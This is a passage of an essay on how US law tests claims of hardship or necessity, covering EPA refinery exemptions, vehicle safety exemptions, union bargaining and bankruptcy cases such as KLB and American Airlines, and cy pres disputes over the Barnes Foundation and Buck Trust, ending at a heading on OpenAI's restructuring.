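Whether the refinery recovers its costs also depends on when it buys credits. If it sells its fuel while credits cost 50 cents, it recovers 5 cents a gallon. If it then waits to buy the credits until they cost $1, it spends 10 cents a gallon and loses $25 million on the year's sales. It would have gained if the price had fallen. The EPA argued that refineries should avoid this risk by buying credits steadily as they sell fuel. A loss from waiting looks like self-created hardship, at least for a refinery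 that had the cash to buy earlier.

### What the courts decided

In *HollyFrontier* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a refinery could seek to extend a hardship exemption that had lapsed for a year, rejecting ethanol producers' argument that there was nothing left to "extend". A refinery that complied in one year can therefore still plead hardship in the next.

The D.C. Circuit threw out the 2022 denials in *Sinclair* (2024). It held that the EPA had considered only the cost of compliance, although Congress had told it to consider hardship and other economic factors. The court also found that the EPA had not proved that each refinery recovered its full costs, and could not assume that the refineries bought credits steadily, because the law lets them choose when to buy.

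The court also ruled that the fuel standard need not be the only cause of the hardship, as long as the hardship would not have happened without it. Suppose a refinery can survive a loss of $10 million in a year. A fire costs it $7 million, and it spends $6 million on credits that it cannot recover. It could have survived either loss alone, but not both, so the credits are a cause of its failure even though the fire did more damage. If it recovers the full cost of its credits, it loses $7 million with or without an exemption, so the credits do not cause any hardship.

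Another appeals court had already overturned some of the denials in *Calumet*. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside because the case belonged in the D.C. Circuit. The Court did not consider whether refineries pass on their costs.

The EPA still believes that refiners in competitive markets recover the cost of credits. But since August 2025 it has normally followed the Department of Energy's scores. When the department judges a refinery's viability, it assumes the refinery recovers none of that cost, which the EPA concedes "likely overestimates" the cost of compliance. The missing price data now helps refineries, whereas in 2022 it counted against them.

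### From no exemptions to four in five

Approval rates have depended heavily on who runs the EPA. During Donald Trump's first term, the agency gave refineries a full exemption even when the Department of Energy recommended half, and it granted 31 exemptions for 2018 alone. Under Joe Biden, it reversed those exemptions and approved none of the 131 petitions it decided in 2022 and 2023. Since August 2025, in Trump's second term, it has approved 186 of 231 petitions.

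| Decisions | Petitions | Full exemption | Half exemption | Denied or ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April and June 2022 | 105 | 0 | 0 | 105 |
| July 2023 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| August 2025 | 175 | 63 | 77 | 35 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 August 2026 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 31 August 2026 | 34 | 18 | 11 | 5 |

The change of president explains only part of this, because after *Sinclair* any administration would have had to stop denying petitions on the 2022 theory alone. But the wording of the hardship provision did not change, and many of the petitions approved in 2025 covered years for which the EPA had earlier refused relief.

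Many decisions also came too late to make much difference. The EPA is supposed to rule within 90 days, yet the batch it decided in August 2025 went back to 2016. An exempt refinery that has already complied gets its credits back, but credits expire. Of the 5.34 billion credits covered by that batch, only 1.41 billion were still usable, according to Growth Energy's *Seven Points on EPA’s SRE Decision*. Late refusals had little effect either. When the EPA reversed the 2018 exemptions in 2022, it didn't make the refineries hand over the missing credits because it feared that sudden demand for 1.4 billion of them would disrupt the market.

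The current approach may not last. AgWired's *RFA Files Challenge to Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) reported that the Renewable Fuels Association, an ethanol trade group, had asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the August 2026 exemptions. The group was already challenging the 2025 exemptions. It argues the EPA's own analysis shows that small refineries do not bear a disproportionate burden. EPA (2026) announced that the Department of Energy is reviewing how it uses its 2011 method.

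### Who bears the cost of an exemption

When the EPA exempts a refinery, someone else either loses ethanol sales or has to supply more credits, depending on whether the agency planned for the exemption.

Suppose refiners are due to sell 100 billion gallons of fuel and the EPA wants 10 billion gallons of renewable fuel. With no exemptions, it would set the renewable share at 10%. If it expects to exempt refineries that make 20 billion of those gallons, it can set the share at 12.5% of the remaining 80 billion. The other refiners then cover the difference, and drivers pay more if those refiners pass on their costs. If the EPA keeps the share at 10% and grants the exemptions later, refiners need credits for only 8 billion gallons, and ethanol producers and the farmers who supply them may lose sales.

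The EPA had expected to exempt 990 million credits for 2025 but exempted 1.76 billion. In October 2026 it proposed adding the extra 770 million to what refiners must supply later, according to Biomass Magazine's *EPA proposes 2 options for reallocating waived 2025 RFS blending obligations*. It held a hearing on the plan in November. It had added back only 70% of earlier exemptions from 2023 to 2025.

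Ethanol producers want the EPA to add back all the exempted fuel volume. AFPM (2025), a refiners' trade group, opposed adding back any of it, arguing that doing so would harm consumers and manufacturers. Neither ethanol producers nor rival refiners can easily check whether an exemption was justified, because the EPA withholds each refinery's scores and financial details as confidential business information.

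### The file a small carmaker has to submit

US vehicle safety law has a hardship exemption that requires more detailed evidence. Under 49 U.S.C. 30113, a manufacturer that made no more than 10,000 vehicles in its most recent year of production can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to exempt it from a safety standard for up to three years. It must show that compliance would cause "substantial economic hardship" and that it has tried in good faith to comply. The agency must also find that the exemption is in the public interest.

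A federal regulation, 49 CFR 555.6, lists what the manufacturer must submit:

- every part it would have to change, and the cost of changing each one immediately or after one, two or three years, depending on the length of exemption it wants
- the price increase per vehicle that would cover those costs, and the likely effect of that increase
- its balance sheets and income statements for the past three years, and a forecast of both for the year after a refusal
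- a chronology of its efforts to comply, set against the history of the standard
- the other ways of complying that it considered, and why it rejected each one
- the steps it will take during the exemption, and the date by which it will comply or stop making the vehicle

Suppose a company makes 200 sports cars a year and cannot meet a new airbag standard. A rushed design would cost $3 million, but in two years the company could adapt another manufacturer's system for $1.2 million. To recover the cost from one year's sales, it would have to add $15,000 to the price of each car now or $6,000 in two years. If it can show that its customers would pay the extra $6,000 but not $15,000, it has a good case for a two-year exemption. If they would pay the extra $15,000, its claim of hardship is weak.

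The manufacturer has to estimate how much of the cost it can pass on to customers, which the EPA could not work out for individual refineries. Its forecast for the year after a refusal shows what it expects to happen without relief. The chronology can show that a company caused its own hardship, for example if it knew about the standard for four years but first called an airbag supplier in the last month.

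The manufacturer writes the application and has an incentive to make its forecast pessimistic. But the agency can compare the forecast with three years of accounts, and it publishes a notice of the application so that others, including suppliers and competitors, can comment. If the agency grants the exemption, each car must carry a label showing buyers which standards it does not meet.

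## Employers who plead competition

Small carmakers that plead hardship send their evidence to a government agency, but an employer that does so in wage talks may have to show its evidence to the workers' union, which can then decide whether to accept less. US law requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith, though neither has to agree to anything. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, rules on complaints that one side has broken this duty, and the federal appeals courts review its rulings.

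### Proving that a raise is unaffordable

The Supreme Court set out the basic rule in *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co.* (Black, 1956). A union had asked for a raise of ten cents an hour. The company answered that it was short of capital, had never paid a dividend, and would go out of business if it gave more than 2½ cents. The union asked to have an accountant examine the books, then asked for any records that would support the claim. The company refused both requests and said the union had no legal right to the records.

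The Board found that the company had not bargained in good faith and ordered it to substantiate its claim, and the Supreme Court upheld the Board. Black reasoned that if a company's inability to pay is important enough to raise in bargaining, it is "important enough to require some sort of proof of its accuracy". Unions had sometimes dropped wage claims because an employer was in trouble, and workers had even voted for pay cuts. A union that can't check the employer's claim has to guess whether it is true, and if the union wrongly assumes it is false, its members could lose their jobs.

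The duty has limits. The Board asked only for "reasonable proof", in a form that would not hold up the talks, and the Court said that some claims of inability to pay might require no evidence. Three justices, who dissented in part, thought the Board had treated the refusal as decisive when it should have considered the whole course of the negotiations. Even an employer whose books disprove its claim does not have to grant the raise, though it loses its best argument against one.

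### Unable or unwilling

For years the Board treated employers that said they were losing out to competitors the same as employers that said they could not pay. It reversed that position in *Nielsen Lithographing Co* (Stephens, Devaney and colleagues, 1991). In 1983 Nielsen, a printing company, had asked its union for cuts to health benefits, overtime rates and holiday pay. It produced charts showing that its labour costs had risen while its sales fell, and said it was losing work to printers that paid less. But its negotiator repeatedly told the union that the company was still profitable, saying, "We're making money, but we're not competitive."

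The union asked for 14 kinds of information. Nielsen supplied what concerned the union's members but withheld its tax returns and financial statements, the forecasts it had given to banks, its supervisors' pay and its managers' expense reports. The Board ruled against Nielsen in 1986, but an appeals court set that ruling aside. In 1991 the Board voted three to one that Nielsen had done nothing wrong.

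The majority distinguished an employer that "can't pay" from one that "does not want to pay". An employer must open its books only if it claims that it cannot pay now or will be unable to pay during the contract under negotiation. Predicting that high wages will eventually ruin the company does not create that duty.

The length of the contract can therefore determine which claim the employer is making. Suppose the dairy makes $10,000 a year and has $100,000 in the bank. Its ten drivers each work 2,000 hours a year and ask for $2 more an hour. The raise would cost $40,000 a year, so the dairy would lose $30,000 a year and run out of money early in the fourth year. It could pay the raise for the whole of a three-year contract but not a five-year one.

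Board member Oviatt, who voted with the majority, added a practical reason for the distinction. An accountant can tell whether a company is solvent today, but forecasting whether it will be competitive in three years requires knowing its future investments and prices, the state of its market, and its rivals' mostly secret plans. Oviatt expected the two sides' experts to disagree about all of this and the wage talks to stall.

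Chairman Stephens, in dissent, agreed that a company should not have to open its books because it voiced a vague worry about the distant future. But Nielsen had said it was already losing business and its employees were already losing jobs. Its president had written to the union that "our employees' jobs are at stake". Nielsen was using its present condition to justify deep cuts, so Stephens thought the union should have been able to check that condition.

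Stephens had the better argument about Nielsen, whose warnings about jobs made sense only as claims about its finances. Oviatt's objection applies to forecasts, and the union could have checked the lost sales without a forecast. The majority's test also lets an employer avoid scrutiny through its choice of words. Arlington Metals told its union it was standing on a "melting" iceberg. In 2019 the Board treated this as a claim of competitive disadvantage rather than inability to pay, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Why It's Critical That Employers Choose Words Carefully at the Bargaining Table*. In *NLRB Tips Scales in Favor of Employers When Drawing Distinctions Between Claims*, the lawyers Porzio and Franks (2019) counted the decision among several that year that favoured employers.

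### What KLB's union asked for

An employer that blames competition may have to hand over the information needed to check that claim, but it does not have to disclose all its financial records. The D.C. Circuit explained this rule in *KLB Industries, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (Tatel, 2012).

KLB made aluminium parts in Bellefontaine, Ohio, where 16 workers belonged to the union. In September 2007 it asked them to take a 20% pay cut, and later reduced this to 8% in the first year and 2% in each of the next two. It said that it faced competition from Asian manufacturers, that its production costs were rising and that productivity had fallen. The union wrote back that it wanted to test these claims, and asked for:

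1. a list of current customers
2. every price quote from the past five years, and which ones had won the work
3. the work KLB had sent to outside companies in that time that union members used to do
4. the customers that had stopped buying in the past five years
5. a full price list
6. any market studies of its products
7. a calculation of what the pay cuts would save, including overtime

The union planned to ask the former customers why they had left. Some might have found KLB's prices too high, in which case a pay cut could help. Others might have left because of late deliveries, which lower wages would not fix.

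KLB answered that it wanted to be competitive, as any other company would, and refused to provide anything except an estimate of the savings. It expected to save $36,177 in the first year, $44,498 in the second and $62,652 in the third. Its letter, as the dissenting judge quoted it, gave the total as $133,327, but the three figures add up to $143,327. The union had asked for the calculations behind the estimate and never got them. Four days after its reply, KLB locked the workers out and began hiring replacements.

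At the hearing, KLB produced a chart of sales to its top 20 customers to show that it was under pressure. KLB had never mentioned the chart during the negotiations. The chart could have shown the union that KLB had won a customer worth $1 million in 2006 and lost it in 2007.

The Board ruled against KLB, and the court upheld the ruling two to one. Tatel accepted that competition "haunts every company" and that KLB did not have to submit to an audit. But KLB had given competition as its main reason for the proposed pay cuts, so the union was entitled to information to verify that claim. The lockout was also illegal because the workers could not sensibly respond to the proposal without that information.

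| What the employer says | What it has to give the union |
|---|---|
| It cannot pay during this contract | Enough for a full audit, such as three years of accounts and tax returns, forecasts given to banks, and managers' pay |
| It needs lower wages to compete | Specific information that would test the claim, such as prices and lost customers |
| It does not want to pay more | No financial information, though it must still answer relevant questions about its union members' pay and conditions |

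The second row gives the legal principle that matters most for companies that blame their rivals. A company that uses competition as an argument must let the other side check it, though it can keep its customer list private by not making the argument. Stephens had similarly suggested in a footnote to the *Nielsen* dissent that even an employer that only compared its labour costs with its rivals' should have to support the comparison.

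Judge Henderson, dissenting in KLB's case, thought the company had said too little to trigger any duty to give the union information. She argued that nearly every American manufacturer competes with "Asian firms", and KLB had not named one. In her view, the only claims anyone could check were about production costs and productivity, and the union had not asked about either. She was right that the request fitted those two claims badly, but the prices and lost customers it asked about were relevant to KLB's main complaint, which was about Asian competition. If that complaint was too vague to check, it was also a poor reason to cut pay.

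The court did not decide how far such a request can go. KLB had argued that it owed the union nothing, and never claimed that particular items on the list were irrelevant. The court issued its ruling in December 2012, more than five years after the lockout began.

### Cancelling a union contract in bankruptcy

KLB was negotiating a new contract. Escaping an existing contract is harder, but bankruptcy law gives employers a way to do it. In February 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that a bankrupt company could abandon a union contract if the contract was a burden and the balance of fairness favoured ending it. The company did not have to ask a court first. Unions immediately lobbied Congress, which passed section 1113 of the Bankruptcy Code by the end of June.

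Under section 1113, the contract stays in force until a bankruptcy judge approves its cancellation. Before applying, the company must propose changes to the union, based on the most complete and reliable information available. The changes must be "necessary to permit the reorganization" and fair to creditors, workers and everyone else affected. The company must also give the union the information it needs to evaluate the proposal, and negotiate in good faith until the hearing. The judge can then cancel the contract only if the union rejected the proposal without good cause and the balance of fairness clearly favours cancellation. The company must prove that each of these conditions has, more likely than not, been met.

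Unlike KLB, a company that uses section 1113 must share information whether or not the union asks it to prove its claims. The statute also makes it harder to make workers bear all the sacrifice, because the judge will look at what lenders, shareholders and managers are giving up.

### Two readings of "necessary"

Congress did not define "necessary", and two appeals courts soon disagreed about what it meant. The Third Circuit read it strictly in *Wheeling-Pittsburgh Steel Corporation v. United Steelworkers of America* (Sloviter, 1986).

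Wheeling-Pittsburgh, the seventh-largest US steelmaker, had borrowed heavily to modernise its plants. Its long-term debt rose from $170 million in 1979 to $527 million in 1984, just as a recession hit the industry. Its workers accepted cuts twice in 1982. When the company asked them to give up scheduled raises at the end of 1984, the union agreed to postpone the raises while its accountants examined the company's finances. After the accountants confirmed that the company was in trouble, the union postponed the raises indefinitely. This is the result Black had hoped for in *Truitt*.

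The union refused a fourth concession until the company's lenders made one too, and in April 1985 the company filed for bankruptcy. It then proposed to reduce labour costs from $21.40 to $15.20 an hour for five years. It based the figure on a worst-case forecast and offered the workers nothing more if business went better. It also refused to provide some of the information the union's advisers had asked for. A bankruptcy judge let the company cancel the contract, and the workers went on strike.

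The Third Circuit overturned the judge's decision. Sloviter read "necessary" to mean "essential", and thought Congress was mainly concerned with preventing the company's liquidation rather than securing its long-term health. The early drafts of the law supported this reading. One senator had proposed allowing only the "minimum modifications" that would permit a reorganisation, and the senators and representatives who wrote the final text said they had kept the substance of that proposal.

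Sloviter objected most to the lack of a "snap back", a clause that would raise pay if the company recovered. A company might need to hold pay to $15.20 an hour if its worst forecast came true, but it might not need to if steel prices rose. Without the clause, workers would bear the losses in a bad year, and creditors would probably get the extra money in a good one.

By the time of the ruling, the company and the union had agreed on labour costs of $18 an hour, plus a bonus if steel prices rose. The settlement suggests the company had asked for larger concessions than it needed, although the strike may have forced it to pay more than it could safely afford.

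The Second Circuit in New York took a looser view a year later. Quimbee's *Truck Drivers Local 807, etc. v. Carey Transportation, Inc* describes Carey as a transport company that had steadily lost money and wanted new concessions from its drivers. The court ruled that the changes must be necessary but need not be the bare minimum. It told judges to consider what a company needs "to attain financial health", and treated the large gap between Carey's pay and its competitors' lower pay as a reason to let it cancel the contract. In 1988, Pratt, writing for the same court, followed *Carey* and let Royal Composing Room cancel its union contract too.

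The two readings can produce different wages. Suppose a bankrupt dairy pays its drivers $30 an hour. At $27 it could pay its bills and stay open. At $24 it would match its rivals and could also borrow to replace its old trucks. The Third Circuit would probably allow a cut to $27 and no further, while the Second Circuit might allow $24. Under the strict reading, the company must prove that the contract threatens its survival, while under the looser one it can also use evidence that it is falling behind its rivals.

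Sloviter's reading fits the history of the statute better, but a cut just large enough to keep a company alive may not be enough for long. American Airlines avoided bankruptcy in 2003 by getting its employees to accept cuts of $1.8 billion a year, but it went bankrupt eight years later.

### American Airlines and its rivals' contracts

American Airlines is based in Texas but filed for bankruptcy in New York, where courts applied the looser reading. In *In re AMR Corp* (Lane, 2012), a bankruptcy judge considered whether the airline could cancel its pilots' contract. American wanted changes worth $370 million a year, about a fifth of what the pilots cost it.

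American had detailed evidence that it was losing to competitors. It had lost more than $10 billion since 2001, and in 2011 it was the only large US network airline to lose money. Low-cost airlines flew on 49 of its top 50 routes, up from 39 in 2003. Its older rivals, such as Delta and United, had all used bankruptcy to cut pay, pensions and debt. American spent 24% more on labour per seat-mile than those rivals did on average, and 79% more than the low-cost airlines did.

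The pilots' union admitted that American's pilots cost more than its rivals' but argued that the changes were not necessary. It thought a merger with US Airways was inevitable and would require smaller sacrifices. It also said that American had set its profit targets too high, which inflated the savings it wanted from workers, and that rivals' labour costs would catch up with American's by 2014.

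Lane rejected these arguments after a three-week trial. No merger agreement was yet before the court. The profit targets were "aggressive but not unreasonable" because they were within the range that analysts expected of other airlines. American had already spent years waiting for its rivals' costs to rise to match its own, and they had not. Lane also found it significant that the union's experts had not offered their own business plan.

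American proved that it needed savings, but that did not justify all its demands. Lane checked the disputed ones against the airline's business plan and its rivals' pilot contracts. Most passed, including changes that would let smaller partner airlines do more of American's flying, but two did not.

American wanted an unlimited right to lay pilots off temporarily, but FlightGlobal reported that its contract already let it lay off 2,000 and its business plan called for only 400. It also wanted an unlimited right to codeshare within the US, which means selling seats under its own name on flights that other airlines operate. According to FlightGlobal, this was more than its rivals' contracts allowed, and American had not explained why it needed so much freedom. Lane refused the whole request on 15 August 2012 because of these two demands.

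Rivals' contracts are good evidence because they show the terms on which other airlines actually operate, whereas a company can write a business plan to suit its case. But those terms can change with each bankruptcy. One of American's experts testified that each of the earlier bankrupt airlines had entered bankruptcy with some of the industry's highest labour costs and left with some of its lowest. Suppose four airlines all pay their pilots $100 an hour, and one cuts its rate to $80 in bankruptcy. The other three now pay more than a competitor does, and each can cite that fact in its own bankruptcy. Once all four pay $80, none has an advantage over the others, and every pilot earns $20 an hour less. The bankruptcies were not the only cause of lower wages, since low-cost airlines would have pushed them down somewhat anyway.

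The refusal delayed American by less than three weeks. Mondaq (2012) reports that the airline sent the union a revised proposal the next day and applied again on 17 August, and that Lane approved the cancellation on 4 September. JD Supra's *Court Denies American Airlines' Motion to Reject CBAs* compared the case with the bankruptcy of the baker Hostess, where another judge also refused a first request on narrow grounds and left the unions with few options. A company loses little by asking for too much if it can drop the excess and reapply. But the pilots kept some protection against layoffs and codesharing that they would have lost if Lane had approved the first request.

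American and the union later agreed on a new contract. A group of pilots appealed, partly because they had lost the right to take some of their pension as a lump sum. The Second Circuit ruled against them in December 2015, according to Treacy's *Supplement B Pilot Beneficiaries v. AMR Corp. (In re AMR Corp.)*. The court relied in part on statistics showing that pilots who could take a lump sum were more likely to retire, which strained the pension plan. The union's prediction of a merger proved correct when American and US Airways combined in December 2013.

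## Changing a charity's purpose

American Airlines had to persuade either its pilots' union or a judge to let it out of its contract. A charity that wants to abandon its purpose usually has nobody to bargain with, because the founder is often dead and the members of the public it serves never signed an agreement. The trustees have to ask a court unless the founding documents let them change the purpose themselves.

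The state attorney general usually represents the public in such cases, and few other people can take part. *Barnes Foundation Case Dismissed, Relocation to Philadelphia Will Proceed* (O'Donnell, 2011), which discusses an art gallery near Philadelphia, explains that even a museum's members and supporters cannot go to court over its management. This restriction keeps out people with no real stake in the charity, but when the attorney general agrees with the trustees, the judge may hear only one side.

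### Deviation and cy pres

A court can change how a charity pursues its purpose (deviation) or change the purpose itself (cy pres, from the Norman French for "as near as possible"). The Uniform Trust Code, a model law, has a section on each. *The Secret Economy of Charitable Giving* (Tait, 2015) reported that 31 states had adopted the code.

Section 412 covers deviation, which allows a court to change a trust's terms if, "because of circumstances not anticipated by the settlor" (the founder), the change "will further the purposes of the trust". The North Carolina General Assembly's *Modification or termination because of unanticipated circumstances or inability to administer trust* reproduces this wording. The new terms must match what the founder would probably have wanted, as far as practicable.

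Section 413 covers cy pres, which lets a court redirect money when a charitable purpose "becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve, or wasteful" (Montana Code Annotated, *Cy pres*, 2023). The new use must be consistent with the founder's charitable purposes.

"Impracticable" is as vague here as it is in contract law. In 2007 the Iowa Supreme Court agreed with commentators that "no precise definition of the standard exists", and a Washington, D.C., judge quoted in Tait (2018) could find no local case that defined the word. "Wasteful" is a little clearer. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts defines it as having a fund far larger than its purpose needs, and adds that the present use is not wasteful merely because there is a "better use" for the money.

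Suppose the founder of the dairy left $1 million in trust to give every pupil at the town's school a glass bottle of milk each school day. The trust earns $50,000 a year, enough to buy 250 pupils a $1 bottle on each of 200 school days.

| What changes | What a court would probably allow |
|---|---|
| Nobody makes glass bottles any more | Cartons (deviation, since the pupils still get their milk) |
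| The school closes | Milk for pupils at the nearest school (cy pres, since the purpose is impossible) |
| The trust's shares soar and it earns $5 million a year | Milk for the pupils, with the surplus going to something similar, such as school lunches (cy pres, since spending it all on milk would be wasteful) |
| The trustees learn that $50,000 would do more good if they spent it on malaria nets | No change |

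The distinction between deviation and cy pres matters because courts grant deviation more readily. If the founder had also wanted to reduce litter, glass would be part of the purpose, and the trustees might need cy pres to switch to cartons. Tait cited a complaint by the legal scholar Alex Johnson that judges can decide a case by choosing which label to put on the change.

### A gallery that was running out of money

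Albert Barnes made a fortune from an antiseptic and spent much of it on modern art. In 1922 he set up a foundation in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, to promote art education, and endowed it with $6 million. Its collection includes 181 Renoirs, 69 Cézannes and 60 Matisses. Barnes prohibited selling or lending any of the art, and required the paintings to stay "in exactly the places" where they hung when he and his wife died. He also banned new buildings on the site, as well as receptions, dinners and tea parties.

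After Barnes died in 1951, the endowment gradually ran down. Goldman, in *Just What the Doctor Ordered*, blamed the founder's restrictions on investment and the cost of constant litigation. A world tour of the paintings in the 1990s raised about $16 million, but half went on renovations. According to The Art Law Blog's *More on the lack of financial problems at the Barnes* (2012), only about $4 million of the rest remained by January 2004, in an account restricted to capital improvements.

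In September 2002 the trustees asked a Pennsylvania court for permission to move the gallery to central Philadelphia. Three charitable foundations, Pew, Lenfest and Annenberg, had offered to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved and its board grew from five to 15 members.

Pennsylvania used an older and stricter test for deviation than section 412. The trustees had to show that, because of circumstances Barnes had not anticipated, keeping to the terms would "defeat or substantially impair" the foundation's purpose. Showing that a change would further that purpose was not enough.

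In January 2004 Judge Stanley Ott accepted that the foundation's finances had reached "a critical point" and approved the larger board, but did not yet allow the move. He found that the trustees had not "clearly and convincingly" shown that the move was necessary, and he wanted proof that it was "the least drastic deviation" that would stabilise the foundation. He ordered them to find out whether they could raise at least $50 million by selling art that did not hang in the gallery, or an unused country estate that Barnes had owned. He also demanded a business plan for the Philadelphia gallery.

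Ott wrote that the ethical objection to museums selling art to pay their bills "may have to yield to the donor's expressed wishes", according to Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood*. His order forced the trustees to quantify the alternative, which Valhi had never done before it tried to sell its nuclear waste business to a rival.

ArtsJournal's *Appraisal* reported that the assets were valued at less than $50 million. After six more days of hearings, Ott approved the move on 13 December 2004. He concluded that selling the other assets "would not halt the foundation's downward financial spiral", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004). He also concluded that the trustees had now proved the move was the least drastic change. The new building would recreate the old gallery, with the paintings in the same arrangement. Ott still doubted that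 the foundation would meet its fundraising targets, and said he would not be surprised to see it back in court.

### What the judge did not hear

Only the attorney general had the authority to demand information about other ways to save the gallery. But the attorney general's office backed the trustees before the hearings began. In his January opinion, Judge Ott complained that the office "merely sat as second chair to counsel for The Foundation", which left him to raise the questions about money.

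Lincoln University, which nominated most of the foundation's board, opposed the move at first. It dropped its opposition after the governor negotiated a compromise and promised the university more state funding. The only opponents left in the case were three of the foundation's art students, and Ott let them argue against the move but not appeal. The students and their lawyers spent about $30,000 on the case, and the foundation spent at least $1.5 million.

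The foundation was also partly responsible for its shortage of money. In 1996 it sued its neighbours and the township, alleging that their objections to visitors and parking were racially motivated, which led to an expensive legal fight. In contract law, a company's own part in causing its difficulty counts against it. The wording of the deviation test contains no such rule, perhaps because refusing a change would mainly hurt students and visitors. A court can instead remove bad trustees or make them repay losses, but only if someone with the right to sue asks it to.

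The donors also created part of the necessity, since they could have offered their money to keep the gallery in Lower Merion. Goldman, who wanted the gallery to move, thought that without the donors' condition the trustees would probably never have asked to relocate, and that a court would almost certainly have refused if they had. If new donors can make a rescue conditional on breaking the founder's terms, those terms offer little protection when money is short. This problem also bears on the restructuring of OpenAI's nonprofit.

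Ott's search for alternatives was also incomplete because it covered only art outside the gallery. Selling one or two of the 181 Renoirs would have broken the ban on sales, but it might have been a smaller change than moving all of them. Nobody with full rights in the case pressed this argument.

Opponents later tried to reopen the case. A critic in Broad Street Review wrote that the county had a plan to make the gallery solvent in Lower Merion at no cost to taxpayers, and that Ott refused to hear it. In 2011 Ott again found no reason to revisit the decision, according to *Barnes Foundation's disputed relocation is upheld by judge* (Los Angeles Times, 2011).

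The move has gone well. The gallery had attracted about 60,000 visitors a year in Lower Merion and hoped for more than 200,000 in Philadelphia. It received close to two million in its first seven years there and has a healthy endowment, according to Rustow's *What Has Been Lost at the Barnes*. These results answer Ott's doubts about the business plan, but they cannot show whether a smaller change would have been enough. As Ott had predicted, the foundation went back to court, and it announced that it had won permission to lend some of the paintings from its galleries (Barnes Foundation, 2023).

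### A fortune for one rich county

The Barnes trustees had too little money to keep to the founder's terms. The San Francisco Foundation wanted to spend some of its money elsewhere because it had so much.

Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, died in 1975. She left most of her estate to care for the needy in Marin and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there, with the San Francisco Foundation in charge of the grants. Her main asset was 69,156 shares in an oil company, which the tax authorities valued at about $170 each, or $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought them for $3,665 each, or $253 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the country, and the foundation also served four other counties, including San Francisco. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, Marin was getting far more in grants than the other four combined.

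The foundation's own rules let it vary a donor's purpose, but only by a unanimous vote. In January 1984 four members of its grants committee voted to spend some of the money outside Marin, two voted against and one abstained. The foundation then asked a court to apply cy pres. According to *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987), the foundation argued that the size of the trust, Marin's wealth and the greater needs of the other counties made the restriction "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient". It did not argue that it had met all of Marin's charitable needs, or that spending the money there was illegal or impossible.

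This time the attorney general opposed the trustees, and so did the county and a council of local charities. They drew on the foundation's own files. In January 1983 its director had written that good grant applications from Marin far exceeded the trust's income and would continue to do so for at least five years. A consultant it hired that year thought no amount of giving was likely to eliminate a community's needs. A 1979 legal memo had warned that no US court had yet applied cy pres as liberally as such a request would require.

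Judge Homer Thompson, who heard the case in 1986, refused early in the trial to admit evidence about needs in other counties. The foundation could still try to show that its spending in Marin was inefficient, so its staff had to testify against grants they had previously praised. Its lawyer maintained that the staff had called the grants effective, but less effective than grants elsewhere might have been. The charities that had received the grants were furious, and the director later called the testimony the most unfortunate part of the trial.

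The foundation gave up in July and resigned as trustee. A group that wanted the money spent more widely continued the case without the foundation, so Thompson still had to rule. On 15 August he refused to change the will, holding that "neither inefficiency nor ineffective philanthropy constitutes impracticability". Nobody appealed, so no higher court considered the point. The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees, including about $3.9 million to the foundation's lawyers.

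### Why doing more good was not enough

Suppose $1 million a year pays for 500 people in Marin to learn to read, and would pay for 1,000 in a poorer county nearby. The trustees can do what the donor asked as long as 500 people in Marin want lessons, even if they could prove that moving the money would double the benefit. The poorer county's needs are relevant only if the court is choosing the best use of the money, which is why Thompson excluded evidence of them.

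If the trustees won with this argument, someone could point out that the same $1 million would teach 5,000 people in a poor country. Almost no local charities and few museums could defend their purposes against that comparison. The trustees would in effect be free to spend the money on whatever they thought best, although the donor had chosen them to carry out a particular purpose.

The San Francisco Foundation's best argument was that Buck had not expected her gift to be worth so much. John Simon, a Yale law professor, noted that donors usually match the breadth of a gift to its size, and thought Buck might have wanted to share an unexpected fortune with Marin's neighbours. Cy pres allows a court to consider what a donor would have wanted, but Thompson found as a fact that Buck wanted the money to stay in Marin whatever its value. Her lawyer said that she and her husband had always believed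 the shares were worth much more than their market price. The foundation could not claim that it had been surprised itself, because it knew what Shell had paid before it accepted the trust.

Courts have been more receptive when a charity can no longer do what the donor asked. The Iowa court allowed trustees to move a memorial fountain and garden after the city demolished the site for redevelopment. Fisk University, a historically black university in Nashville, had promised the painter Georgia O'Keeffe that it would never sell the 101 artworks she gave it. A Tennessee court found that Fisk's finances made this promise impossible to keep. Fisk's president had testified about its budget cuts, and nobody contradicted her. The court let Fisk sell a half share in the collection to an Arkansas museum for $30 million, on terms that kept the art in Nashville part of the time.

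Fisk, like the Barnes trustees, had to prove that it lacked the money to keep its promise. It did not have to show that an Arkansas museum would make better use of the paintings, though the court considered public access when it chose between rival plans for the collection.

### When the money outgrows the purpose

Critics reply that holding charities to rigid purposes wastes money that could help people now. A donor cannot foresee how a county, a disease or a share price will change over a century. Tait argues that donors also get benefits such as tax relief and status in return for their gifts, so the public has some claim on how charities use the money. She would give the donor's wishes less weight as time passes.

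One of the critics' examples is a trust for the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania, which by 2000 had accumulated almost $800 million in unspent income, more than $650,000 for each of the school's 1,163 pupils. Anger over the Buck case helped persuade reformers to add "wasteful" to the grounds for cy pres, and Tait thinks trusts like Hershey's might now qualify on that ground.

It is less clear that the new wording would have helped the San Francisco Foundation, whose director had written that Marin had more good applications than the trust could fund. Waste is harder to prove when a trust has a broad purpose, even if most people would agree that the money is needed more elsewhere. A trust for "charitable purposes" in a whole county can use almost any amount of money, unlike a trust for one school with 1,163 pupils.

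Defenders of the strict rule fear that people will give less if courts rewrite their gifts. Dale knew of no data on whether this happens, and suggested looking at Britain, which greatly widened cy pres in 1960. Without such evidence, the better argument for the strict rule is that trustees should not be able to escape a promise just by changing their minds about what is most useful.

Buck's will was also less restrictive than it looked. It required the trustees to spend the money in Marin, but did not limit the benefits to people who lived there. In 1987 the court used some of the money to fund three large projects in the county, including a centre on ageing, whose research could help people anywhere.

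## OpenAI's restructuring and the need for capital

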